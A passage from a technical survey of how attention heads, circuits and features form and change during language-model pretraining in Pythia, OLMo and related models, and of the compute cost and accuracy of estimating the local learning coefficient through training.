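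The difference is clearer for attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. By the end of training, they make up more than half the heads in each of the three models. Their share grew gradually in Pythia-1B, reaching 46% at 80 billion tokens and 58% at the end. It also grew gradually in OLMoE, but in OLMo it was 7% at 117 billion tokens and 70% at the next checkpoint examined, at 264 billion. Because the curves differ in shape even among models of similar size, a curve from a small model in one family would be a poor forecast for a larger model in another.

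Xu also tested a measure that might give advance notice of a specialised head. It starts from the head's outputs on 2,000 synthetic sequences and finds how evenly they spread over different directions. If $s_i$ are the singular values of the table of outputs, the participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

Outputs spread equally over ten directions give a ratio of 10. The ratio rose from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion in the head that became Pythia-1B's strongest induction head. The head's selectivity for induction was still below 4 at 1.07 billion tokens. The ratio was already high by the checkpoint where the head passed the test in all ten induction heads that Xu examined across the three models. But it also rises in heads that go on to do other things, so a high value suggests that a head is specialising,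 but not in what.

### Changes in the heads that do the work

A model can keep an ability while the attention heads that provide it change. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia-160M, head 4:6 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, 5:9, lost that behaviour late in training, just as head 11:0 became stronger at it. Performance on the tasks stayed level through both changes. Studies of small transformers trained on far fewer tokens had not shown such replacements, and the heads in those models seemed settled once they had formed.

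Xu found the same instability in larger models. Only about a third of the heads that passed the induction test when the circuit first appeared or at the end of training passed at both times. In OLMo, this was because some heads began passing late and none stopped. In Pythia-1B and OLMoE, strong early heads lost the induction pattern. The selectivity of OLMoE's two most selective early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

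Ablation showed that a head whose score falls may have stopped contributing to induction or may still contribute in another way. When the induction circuit had just formed in Pythia-1B, removing three heads that would later drop out of it lowered accuracy on synthetic sequences by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training, all three had become attention sinks, and removing them did not lower accuracy. In OLMoE, removing the head whose selectivity had fallen from 156 to 1 still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points at the end of training, when the intact model scored only 4 to 5%. That head now attended from a token to its earlier occurrence, which Xu regards as one of the steps of induction. Another OLMoE head had done this throughout training and did not pass the induction test at any checkpoint, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

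Heads that had left the circuit and heads that had moved elsewhere within it both had a selectivity near 1, so someone tracking a large model by its scores alone could not tell them apart. Only OLMoE had heads that moved within the circuit, and Xu had one training run per model, so it is unclear how common such heads are.

The evidence at 7 billion parameters concerns factual recall. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tracks OLMo-7B through training on prompts such as "Canada has the capital city of". It uses information flow routes, a method that starts at the predicted token and works back through the network, keeping only connections whose contribution exceeds a threshold. The method needs no corrupted prompts or ablations, so the researchers could apply it to 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion training tokens, and to the finished model.

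They sorted heads by how widely they contributed. General heads contributed across whole sentences, while at the other extreme answer-specific heads contributed only to the answers of particular facts. Of the model's 1,024 heads, the number with any role grew from 113 to 423, with general heads increasing from 94 to 233 and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. From one checkpoint to the next, a general head kept its role 95% of the time and an answer-specific head only 48% of the time. The set of answer-specific heads at 838 billion tokens overlapped little with the set in the finished model, with a ratio of shared to combined heads of just 0.2. Those two checkpoints are almost 2 trillion tokens apart, however, so the low overlap is little evidence of how quickly the set changed.

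MLP layers looked steadier than attention heads, but Hakimi and colleagues warn that their method may have caused this. They applied a higher threshold to MLP layers, and each layer contains thousands of neurons, so it is likely to contribute to almost everything. The study also begins after the period in which Pythia's circuits form. It could not be repeated on Pythia because the tracing method requires attention and MLP layers to run one after the other, and Pythia's run in parallel. As a result, there is no smaller model to compare with the growth from 113 heads to 423.

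Tigges and colleagues compared circuit sizes across models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The average number of components in a circuit correlated with model size at 0.9 for the greater-than task, 0.72 for indirect objects and for verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With at most six models, only the greater-than correlation is strong evidence. They also compared each checkpoint's circuit with earlier ones, dividing the number of shared components by the number found in either circuit. This overlap tended to be higher and fluctuate less in larger models, and it was most volatile in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. By this measure, judging a large model's circuits from a small model's would underestimate their stability.

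### The same steps in different models

If the heads in a circuit change during training, the model might also have changed how it solves the task. Tigges and colleagues examined this for the indirect-object task, first working out the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M. The circuit has three steps. In the sentence about the drink, early heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John", the subject. Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

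For each step, they measured how much of the relevant effect passes through the expected heads:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the expected heads}}{\text{effect of ablating everything that could feed the next step}}$$

For example, the S-inhibition heads' share is the drop in performance from cutting their input to the name-movers, divided by the drop from cutting the input from all earlier heads. The researchers reselected the heads at every checkpoint based on their behaviour and the effect of ablating them, so the share could stay high even if one name-mover replaced another.

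The shares were generally above 50% in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the last step. None of the shares changed sharply when individual heads changed. Unlike the larger models, Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token and help with the first step.

This is the best evidence that a finding from a small model also holds in one many times its size, because it comes from interventions on models of every size. But it covers only one task, and Tigges and colleagues took the steps from the smallest model and then looked for them in the others. With a share of 55%, a larger model could still do much of the task in a way that Pythia-160M does not. Tigges and colleagues also expect more variety on harder tasks, which small models cannot solve and which allow more than one algorithm.

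### Components and single neurons

A list of components may describe a task less well than it appears to. Li and Subramani extracted circuits separately for each of 1,000 prompts per task, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included addition, logical expressions, indirect objects and science questions. Each prompt's circuit $C_i$ held the top 10% of components by EAP-IG score, and the task's circuit S held those that appeared for at least half the prompts. Reuse is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over N prompts:

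$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

The median over models and tasks was 88.6% for whole components and 3.9% for single MLP neurons. Ablating the neurons in a task's circuit still usually damaged performance, but those neurons covered very little of what the model used on any one prompt.

The component circuits had high reuse but were not specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. The component circuits overlapped because they consisted largely of the same MLP layers. In Gemma 2 2B, an extreme case, MLP layers make up at least 20 of the 24 components in a circuit, and the model has only 26 MLP layers. Such circuits would share most of their components even if their MLP layers were chosen at random, so part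 of the 88.6% reuse reflects how few large components there are to choose from.

The results also depend on the scoring method. A second method, relevance patching, gave a median component reuse of 78.4%, but its circuits had an overlap of only 0.23 with the EAP-IG circuits for the same task. By comparison, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The Pythia comparison also used EAP-IG, so the sizes and overlaps of its circuits could differ under another method. The shares of the three steps are more reliable because they come from actual patching.

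Li and Subramani also followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through about 4 trillion tokens of training. They used a stricter measure of reuse, which required a component to appear for 95% of prompts. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67% depending on the task, and most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. Reuse stayed between 0 and 26% for the rest of the main training phase. The model performed close to chance on several tasks for most of this time, which makes the circuits for those tasks hard to interpret. This is clearest for indirect object identification, where a larger circuit, with 30% of the components, remained necessary throughout the main phase even though fewer components recurred on nearly every prompt.

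This decline is compatible with the stable circuits in larger Pythia models, because the Pythia comparison was between one circuit per checkpoint and those of earlier checkpoints, whereas reuse is measured across prompts within a checkpoint. But Pythia's training stopped at 300 billion tokens, in the middle of the period when most of OLMo-2-1B's decline occurred, and many current models train for far longer. No model in the study had more than 4 billion parameters, and Li and Subramani note that larger models might have the capacity for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

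### Matching learned features with crosscoders

Neurons are awkward to study partly because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, with each neuron taking part in several. Many researchers therefore look for features, directions in the residual stream that correspond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. A sparse autoencoder finds features by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each activation vector from just a few of them. But the dictionaries of autoencoders trained separately at each checkpoint do not match, so feature 512 at one checkpoint has nothing to do with feature 512 at the next.

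A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted it to follow training. For a token x, let $a^\theta(x)$ be the activation vector at checkpoint θ. The crosscoder reads the vectors from all checkpoints, computes a single list of feature strengths f(x), and rebuilds each checkpoint's vector from that same list:

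$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\,a^\theta(x) + b\Big),\qquad \hat a^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b^\theta$$

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Training minimises

$$\sum_\theta \lVert a^\theta(x) - \hat a^\theta(x)\rVert^2 + \kappa\sum_\theta\sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert W^\theta_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\big)$$

where the first term is the error of reconstruction and the second, with weight κ, penalises the use of many features at once. The vector $W^\theta_{\text{dec},i}$ is the direction of feature i at checkpoint θ.

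The length of that vector shows when a feature exists. Suppose a model learns to represent plural nouns halfway through training. The crosscoder gives the plural feature the same strength at every checkpoint, so a nonzero vector at the early checkpoints would add error and incur the penalty. Training the crosscoder therefore shrinks the vector almost to zero at those checkpoints and leaves it long at the later ones. A researcher can plot the vector's length to see the feature form and compare its direction across checkpoints to see it rotate.

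Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each, and found two main kinds of feature in both. Some exist in the random initial network, weaken suddenly and recover around step 128, and then gradually fade. Others begin to form mainly around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and peak at various later times. The turning point falls at the same step in both models, although they differ in size by a factor of more than 40. This is the widest size gap across which anyone in this line of work has compared when internal structure forms.

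The comparison is loose, though, because it rests on the curves of 50 randomly chosen features per model and the dictionaries differ in size. The small model's dictionary had 98,304 entries and the large model's had 32,768, although the large model's activation vectors are more than five times as long. A smaller dictionary has room mainly for the features that help most with reconstruction, so it is more likely to miss the larger model's rarer features, which might form at other times.

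Other results each come from a single model size. In Pythia-160M, most features that formed during training lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints, and their directions before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to their directions after it. In Pythia-6.9B, previous-token features arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order is consistent with induction heads depending on previous-token heads. However, head scores place the first induction heads at around step 1,000, so whether induction forms early or late in training depends on whether one measures heads or features.

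A feature can also exist without contributing to a given task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore estimated how much zeroing each feature would reduce a model's preference for the correct verb form, and compared this effect across three checkpoints of the same model. For checkpoint c, the relative indirect effect is

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}_{c'}|}$$

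A feature that matters equally at all three checkpoints scores one third at each. In Pythia-1B, a feature that responds to "man" scored 0.52 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 286 billion, so it seems to have mattered early, stopped mattering and later mattered again. A feature that detects prepositions scored 0.99 at the last checkpoint and almost zero at the earlier two. Early features often responded to fragments of words, such as "-ists", while later ones responded to broader categories, such as nouns formed from verbs.

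Bayazit and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models of about one billion parameters each, so their results cover different families but not different sizes. Pythia-1B's accuracy on verb agreement rose from near chance at 128 million training tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. OLMo's accuracy first jumped at 2 billion tokens and levelled off near 33 billion, while its activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

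### The level at which sizes agree

Three of these studies compare model sizes directly, all using Pythia. The same kinds of head appear at every size tested, mostly within the first 8 billion tokens, and features start to form in the same period. For indirect objects, the steps of the algorithm also match across sizes. But the particular heads, their depth, their number and how long they keep their roles differ between sizes. Single neurons can hardly be compared across sizes, since even two prompts for the same task in the same model share few of them. Ge and colleagues found that features form on a similar schedule in two model sizes, but their work leaves open whether the sizes learn the same features, because they trained a separate crosscoder for each model. A single crosscoder could in principle take activations from both sizes if they share a tokenizer.

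Tigges and colleagues suggest that timing might agree across model sizes, even when much else differs, because models learn skills in order of how often they are needed to predict the training text. Models trained on the same text would then learn skills on a similar schedule, whatever their size. Which head implements a skill depends on chance and on what other heads are available. On this account, timing should carry over between sizes only if the training data stay the same. Induction heads form later in OLMo than in Pythia, which fits that prediction but does not establish it, since the models differ in architecture as well as training data.

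A researcher using Pythia-160M to forecast Pythia-2.8B would therefore have correctly predicted roughly when name-mover heads form and the main steps by which the model finds the indirect object. The researcher would have missed the duplicate-token heads and could not have identified which of the larger model's 1,024 heads to look at.

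## What it costs to follow structure through training

Even when a measure works in a large model, researchers may not have enough compute to apply it at every checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues left their largest models out of their ablations because they expected the compute required to grow faster than model size. Another concern was that estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) might take many more samples in larger models, because the estimate comes from random sampling in a space with one dimension per parameter.

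Furman and Lau wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet extended the existing estimation methods to modern networks and datasets. The older methods compute the gradient on the whole dataset at every step. For a Pythia model, one such step would take as much computation as the whole training run. SGLD avoids this by using a small batch. But in early 2024 Timaeus still counted the scale of estimation among its main uncertainties. Its accurate results were limited to simplified networks, and it hoped to analyse GPT-2 by the end of the year.

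About a year later, Timaeus reported that it had scaled its measurements to models with billions of parameters. It said that standard parallel training methods kept memory use manageable, that a few hundred draws over a handful of chains often gave consistent measurements, and that adaptive step sizes made it easier to find workable settings. The announcement contains no measurements to support these claims, but several papers now allow a partial check.

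### Memory

The sampler stores four numbers for every parameter: its current value, its trained value, its gradient and, with adaptive step sizes, a running average. At four bytes per number, sampling Pythia-6.9B takes about 110 gigabytes of memory, plus room for the intermediate results of each pass. Timaeus acknowledges that sampling takes more memory than training, but says researchers can split the text or the network across several chips, as they do in training.

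Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of Pythia-6.9B on a single H200, a data-centre GPU with 141 gigabytes of memory. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) sampled around the parameters of Gemma 2 9B, which by the same count needs slightly more memory than one H200 has. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 1.1 terabytes, or at least eight H200s.

Timaeus's rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it. This is more reassuring for AI companies than for academic researchers who download finished checkpoints, since few of those researchers could train a model as large as the ones they download.

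### Draws and chains

Most published settings fit the claim about draws. They come from Urdshals and colleagues and from three 2026 papers. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* studies small models of physical systems, *Patterning* reweights training data to steer what structure a model forms, and *Towards Spectroscopy*, by Gordon, Baker and colleagues, groups tokens by how a model's components respond to them.

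| Work | Model | Chains | Draws per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* | Granular material, 0.43 million parameters | 16 | 200 |
| *Patterning* | Language model, 3 million | 4 | 300 |
| *Patterning* | Bracket classifiers, 2 or 3 layers | 4 | 5,000 |
| Gordon and colleagues | Pythia-14M | 4 | 100 |
| Urdshals and colleagues | Pythia, 14 to 410 million | 4 | 200 |
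| Urdshals and colleagues | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion | 4 | 100 |

The largest model in the table has about 16,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, but researchers used fewer draws for it. The draw counts are settings the researchers chose, not results of experiments on how many draws are enough. A draw can take more than one SGLD step. Gordon and colleagues took 55 steps between draws, so each of their chains ran for about 5,500 steps, compared with the 100 steps that Urdshals and colleagues used in much larger models.

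A short chain may also explore less of the parameter space. Urdshals and colleagues lowered the step size from 10⁻³ for Pythia-14M to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for Pythia-6.9B, and halved the number of steps. Noise alone moves a parameter by about √(ηS), where η is the step size and S is the number of steps. This distance is 0.45 in the smaller model and 0.017 in the larger. The adaptive sampler rescales these distances, so the real difference may be smaller. But all the chains start from the same point, and short ones can agree partly because none of them has moved far. Agreement between chains therefore doesn't establish that the measurements are accurate. *From Global to Local* used 50,000 steps in networks whose true values are known.

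### The search for settings

Trying four values each of the step size, γ and nβ takes 64 runs. Urdshals and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours for one estimate for Pythia-6.9B, so such a search would occupy a GPU for more than nine days at a single checkpoint.

The adaptive sampler that Timaeus adopted, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, gives each parameter i its own step size:

$$\eta_i = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{v_i}+\delta},\qquad v_i \leftarrow b\,v_i + (1-b)\,g_i^2$$

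Here $g_i$ is the latest gradient for that parameter, $v_i$ is a running average of its square, b is a number between 0 and 1, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradients are typically a hundred times larger than another's gets a step size about a hundred times smaller, so the steepest directions no longer limit every parameter to tiny steps.

This claim has the best published support of the three. *From Global to Local* found that adaptive samplers worked over a wider range of step sizes in simplified networks, and compared two samplers on an attention head in a four-layer language model. When the step size was too large, plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate, while the RMSProp version returned an error value, so a researcher can tell that the step size needs to be smaller.

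The sampler shortens the search for a good setting but doesn't eliminate it. Urdshals and colleagues used six different step sizes for nine Pythia models, and *Patterning in Practice* used 10⁻⁷ for Gemma 2 9B. In *Patterning*, larger steps made the sampler unstable on the bracket classifiers, so those chains needed 5,000 draws. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* lists the signs of a bad setting: large spikes in the recorded loss, a loss that never levels off, draws that remain strongly correlated, and chains that level off at different values. That paper tuned its two families of models separately. Someone following a model through training also has to make these checks at several checkpoints, because one setting must work for all of them.

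### Counting the operations

For each token, a model with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations to make its prediction and another 4N to compute the gradient. The cost of estimating the LLC through training is therefore roughly

$$\text{checkpoints}\times\text{chains}\times\text{steps per chain}\times\text{tokens per step}\times 6N$$

Training also takes about 6N operations per token, so N cancels in the ratio of measurement compute to training compute. The ratio depends only on how many tokens each process uses.

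Suppose a researcher measures all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model with the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used for models below one billion parameters. Four chains of 200 steps, with 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens at each step, use about 52 million tokens per checkpoint. The total is 8.1 billion tokens, or 2.7% of the 300 billion used in training. With 100 steps per chain, their setting for the larger models, the share is 1.3%. Their study used fewer tokens because it covered only checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000.

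These low figures depend on the claim about draws. If the number of steps per chain had to grow in proportion to parameter count, starting from 200 for Pythia-14M, Pythia-6.9B would need almost 100,000. Following that model through all 154 checkpoints would then take about 13 times as much compute as training it.

Refined LLCs take much more computation because each component needs its own chains. For the 144 components of Pythia-1B, chains of 200 steps would use 1.16 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as the training run, and chains of 100 steps would use nearly twice as many. An efficient implementation could save about half of the computation by calculating gradients only for the chosen component's parameters and stopping the backward pass at that component's layer. Even so, measuring every component at every checkpoint would take about as much computation as training the model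 again.

### Published computing times

At 3.5 hours per estimate, one estimate for each of 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B would take about 540 GPU-hours, or a little over three weeks on one H200. Separate estimates for all 1,056 components at every checkpoint would take up to 570,000 GPU-hours. Based on the operation count, the GPU performed about 86 trillion operations per second, less than a tenth of its rated speed at 16-bit precision, so better software or lower precision might reduce these times considerably.

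*From Global to Local* reports that training its four-layer model took about an hour on one TPUv4, a Google chip for machine learning, and that following the refined LLC of one head through training took about 15 minutes. At that rate, following all 32 heads would take about eight hours, or eight times as long as training.

Susceptibilities cost more still, because at every draw the program must also compute the loss on all the text whose influence it is measuring. *Patterning* counts the cost in forward passes, treating a backward pass as three of them:

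| Task, for a language model of 3 million parameters | Forward passes | Relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 15 million | 1 |
| Susceptibilities at one checkpoint | 40 million | about 3 |
| Data for the experiment on induction heads | 7.7 billion | about 500 |

To save time and computation, the researchers collected only enough data for about 4,000 training steps and trained on it repeatedly.

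*Patterning* argues that measurement takes less compute relative to training as models grow. If developers choose the amount of training text that makes the best use of their compute, that amount grows in proportion to the parameter count, so training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. The compute needed to measure a fixed number of components at one checkpoint grows only in proportion to the parameter count. The number of components also grows, but more slowly than the parameter count. Pythia-12B has about 170 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M and 27 times as many components.

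The saving in compute that *Patterning* describes does not occur within the Pythia family, because every model was trained on the same amount of text. For a fixed number of components, the compute needed for measurement and for training grows at the same rate as the models get larger. The largest model also has more components than Pythia-70M, so measuring all of them takes 27 times as much compute relative to training.

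The same paper suggests several ways to reduce this work. Researchers could leave out many heads, which gave similar results even in the small model. They could also train a second model to predict susceptibilities, or intervene only during critical periods of training. The last two ideas had not yet been tested in that paper.

Few other compute budgets are available. Gordon and colleagues used between 16 and 40 H200 GPUs at once for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but did not log the GPU-hours.

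### Storing checkpoints and choosing their spacing

At two bytes per parameter, the 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B take up about 2.1 terabytes and those of Pythia-12B about 3.7, which a few ordinary hard drives can hold. Saving checkpoints more often quickly becomes impractical. Hoogland and colleagues saved their three-million-parameter model every ten steps, and doing the same for Pythia-6.9B would require almost 200 terabytes.

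Sparse checkpoints can miss short events, and a better measure cannot recover what happened between checkpoints. After step 1,000, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a change that begins and ends within 300 steps has about a 70% chance of falling entirely between two of them. Sparse checkpoints can also obscure how a longer change unfolded. In OLMo, the share of attention sinks rose steeply between two of the checkpoints that Xu examined, so it is unclear whether it grew suddenly or steadily.

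A developer could fill a gap between checkpoints by resuming training from a stored one and saving more often. Repeating 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000 steps would take about 0.7% of the full run's compute. But the developer would need the same data order and the optimiser's state, which for Adam, a commonly used optimiser, includes two extra numbers per parameter.

Measuring fewer of the existing checkpoints would take less compute. *Patterning* notes that structure in language models seems to develop on a logarithmic time scale, changing more slowly as training goes on. Ten checkpoints for every tenfold increase in training steps would cover the whole Pythia run with about 52 measurements instead of 154. By step 100,000, however, the checkpoints would be about 26,000 steps apart, and could easily miss a head that changes its role late in training, as some in Pythia-160M do.

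### Ablation, circuits and feature dictionaries

The table below gives illustrative figures for the compute needed to follow Pythia-1B through training by different methods. The ablation and both kinds of LLC estimate use batches of 65,536 tokens, and the LLC chains have 100 steps. The circuit search uses 70 prompts of about 20 tokens, with five gradient computations per prompt. The crosscoder trains on one billion tokens and has 32,768 entries, the size that Ge and colleagues used for Pythia-6.9B.

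| Method | Checkpoints | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores for one task's circuit | 154 | under 0.001% |
| Ablation of each component in turn | 154 | 0.16% |
| LLC of the whole model | 154 | 1.3% |
| Crosscoder for one middle layer | 32 | about 3% |
| Refined LLC of every component | 154 | 100 to 190% |

Ablating a component on one batch takes about a thousandth of the computation of estimating its refined LLC from four chains, and the two measures gave nearly the same final ranking of heads in the three-million-parameter model. A researcher with limited compute could therefore ablate every component first and estimate refined LLCs only for those whose results need further explanation, though this could miss components with backups that compensate for their removal.

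The figure for circuits is misleadingly low because it covers only the scores for connections. The researcher must also test candidate circuits by patching and repeat the whole process for every task. The program also has to hold the outputs and gradients of many components in memory. Although the scores alone require little arithmetic, Tigges and colleagues lacked the resources to extract circuits from the two largest Pythia models.

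A feature dictionary that covers many checkpoints can have more weights than the model it describes. A crosscoder has one encoder and one decoder matrix for every checkpoint. Ge and colleagues trained one on 32 checkpoints of a single layer of Pythia-6.9B, and it has about 8.6 billion weights. Their crosscoder for Pythia-160M has 4.8 billion, about 30 times as many as the model. Extending the larger crosscoder to all 154 checkpoints would bring it to about 41 billion. Researchers who want to follow features therefore have strong reasons to choose few checkpoints or to study one layer at a time.

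### Replacing the sampler

Ji and colleagues avoided most of the sampling by computing each component's Fisher spectrum, the distribution of curvatures in its Fisher information matrix. The matrix for a component with two million parameters has four trillion entries, far too many to store. They used stochastic Lanczos quadrature to estimate the distribution without constructing the matrix, by repeatedly multiplying random directions by it. They used four random directions, with 32 multiplications for each.

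One multiplication takes roughly as much computation as two gradients, so on the same amount of text, the 128 multiplications would take about as much as 256 SGLD steps, compared with 400 steps in four chains of 100. The spectrum saves more computation in the search for settings, because once researchers have it, they can calculate the quadratic part of the LLC estimate for any nβ and γ without another run. Ji and colleagues also used short strings of brackets instead of long passages of text. With these savings, they measured all 144 components of Pythia-1B at all 154 checkpoints. However, the spectrum measures only curvature, so a direction in which the loss rises as u⁴, for example, adds nothing to the count calculated from it.

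## Checking the estimates against known values and against compression

Researchers who estimate the LLC of a large model still have to check whether the estimate is right. They can do this directly by running the same program on a network whose true λ mathematicians have worked out. When the true value is unknown, they can compare the estimate with another property of the model that should rise and fall with λ.

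### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of matrices, with no nonlinear function in between. The product of several matrices is another matrix, so extra layers add redundancy but don't let the network compute anything new. For example, multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the smallest λ among a linear network's optimal parameter settings, and results by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi from the same year allow researchers to compute λ at the other optimal settings.

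A network with two layers of 100 × 100 weights is trained to output zero for every input. If the first matrix is zero and the second is invertible, λ is 5,000. If both are zero, λ is 3,750. The network computes the same function in both cases, but when both matrices are zero, the weights can change more with little effect on the output. Both values of λ are well below 10,000, which is half the number of parameters.

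Lau and colleagues compared their estimates only with the smallest λ, which is a lower bound for the setting they measured. *From Global to Local* used exact values instead. The researchers generated networks of about 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters, with up to 40 layers, and placed each at one of its most redundant optimal settings. They then ran five samplers and recorded the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ.

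SGLD with RMSProp step sizes and a similar sampler modelled on Adam came closest to the known values. At 10 million parameters, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but plain SGLD often diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. The two adaptive samplers worked over a wider range of step sizes, and their errors varied less. They also did best at 1 million and 100 million parameters, though by a narrower margin at 100 million. Their advantage was less clear at 100,000 parameters, so the best sampler may depend on network size.

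Researchers who follow a model through training mostly need the estimates to be in the right order. The adaptive samplers ranked pairs of networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, including some too small to give accurate values. But the networks differed in depth, width and the complexity of the target, so many of their true values must have been far apart. Neighbouring checkpoints of one transformer are probably harder to rank.

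The errors also depended on how redundant the parameter setting was. Computing the exact λ at less redundant settings means solving a series of optimisation problems, which limited this test to networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. Plain SGLD was accurate at these settings but underestimated λ at the most redundant ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated λ at the less redundant settings, and the researchers had no explanation for this. If training moves a model from one kind of setting to the other, the error changes too, so the estimate may rise or fall more than λ does.

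In that comparison, each sampler used the step size that had given the most accurate values on average. Nobody can tune a sampler this way on a transformer, because the true values are unknown. Linear networks also lack some kinds of redundancy. In them, λ is always half the number of independent conditions that the parameters must meet to reach the lowest loss. If the loss instead rises as u⁴ in some parameter u, that parameter must meet one condition, u = 0, but adds 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2. A sampler could do well on linear networks and still mishandle parameters like this.

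In smaller tests, the estimates were too low. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, estimated λ for linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden layer of width r. The theoretical value is λ = 100r − 0.5r², while the curve fitted to the estimates had the terms 87.3r − 0.429r². Ignoring any constant term, the estimates followed the right shape but were 11 to 13% too low.

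Lakkapragada also fitted polynomials, which are regular models, so λ should be half the number of coefficients. The estimates were lower than this, and they fell further when the inputs x came from a narrower interval. Lakkapragada suggests that different polynomials can agree on a short interval, which would make the model singular. In fact, two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval, however short. A likelier cause is the curvature threshold γ/nβ. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, x²⁰ never exceeds one millionth, so its coefficient hardly affects the loss and the sampler treats it as unused, although the true λ counts it in full. (At the highest degrees, the 500 data points also leave some coefficients undetermined.)

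### Why nobody has a true value for a large transformer

The only known way to compute λ exactly is to find coordinates in which the loss becomes a product of powers, then read λ from the exponents. Mathematicians have managed this, or found a shortcut, for a few families of models. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives formulas for λ in networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, trained to add numbers modulo a prime p. With K hidden units, a typical solution has λ = K(3p − 1)/2, because each unit has 3p weights and rescaling makes one of them redundant. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More et al., 2026) uses symmetries in a similar way to analyse a graph attention model.

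These methods depend on a simple model and a fully specified task. A language model's loss depends on the distribution of real text, for which nobody has a formula, and its layers combine attention with other nonlinear functions. A checkpoint is also usually not a minimum of the loss, so strictly speaking λ is undefined there.

Cullen and colleagues had an exact formula, but they tested only whether the estimates rose linearly with p and K. The estimates did rise linearly. The researchers kept the sampler's settings fixed and interpreted absolute values only "up to an estimator-dependent scale".

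### How γ changes the estimate

One reason for such caution is the localization strength γ. If a stronger pull lowers the estimate, as it does for a loss made of parabolas, the straight-line relation between log λ̂ and log γ in "A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking" (March 2026) means that

$$\hat\lambda \approx C\,\gamma^{-s}$$

where C and s depend on the network. With s = 0.5, for instance, raising γ from 1 to 300 would divide the estimate by 17. If the estimate had settled at the true λ over some range of γ, the line would be flat there. A sloping line has no such range, so a researcher can't tell which γ, if any, gives the true value.

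Comparisons at a fixed γ are still possible, on one condition. If s is the same for two checkpoints, a change in γ multiplies both estimates by the same factor and leaves their order and ratio unchanged. If s differs, the ratio depends on γ, and the order may too. Researchers can check this by repeating a few estimates at another value of γ. Comparing numbers from different studies is much riskier, because their settings vary so widely:

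| Work | Networks | nβ | γ | Threshold γ/nβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Global to Local* | Linear, up to 100 million parameters | 72,000 | 1 | 0.000014 |
| Cullen and colleagues | One squaring hidden layer | 30 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Wang and colleagues | Transformer, 3 million | 30 | 200 | 6.7 |
| Urdshals and colleagues | Pythia, 14 million to 6.9 billion | 30 | 300 | 10 |

A direction of curvature 1 contributes almost its full share to the estimate at the benchmark's settings, but would contribute only about 9% of that share at the Pythia settings if the loss were a sum of parabolas. The sampler's success on linear networks is therefore weak evidence that the Pythia estimates are accurate. The Pythia estimates also came from chains of 100 or 200 steps instead of 50,000.

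*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) used γ = 10,000. Its estimates varied by less than 5% across five runs at each of three checkpoints. But a γ that large typically keeps each weight within about 0.01 of its trained value, so the runs could agree this closely even if the estimates were far from λ.

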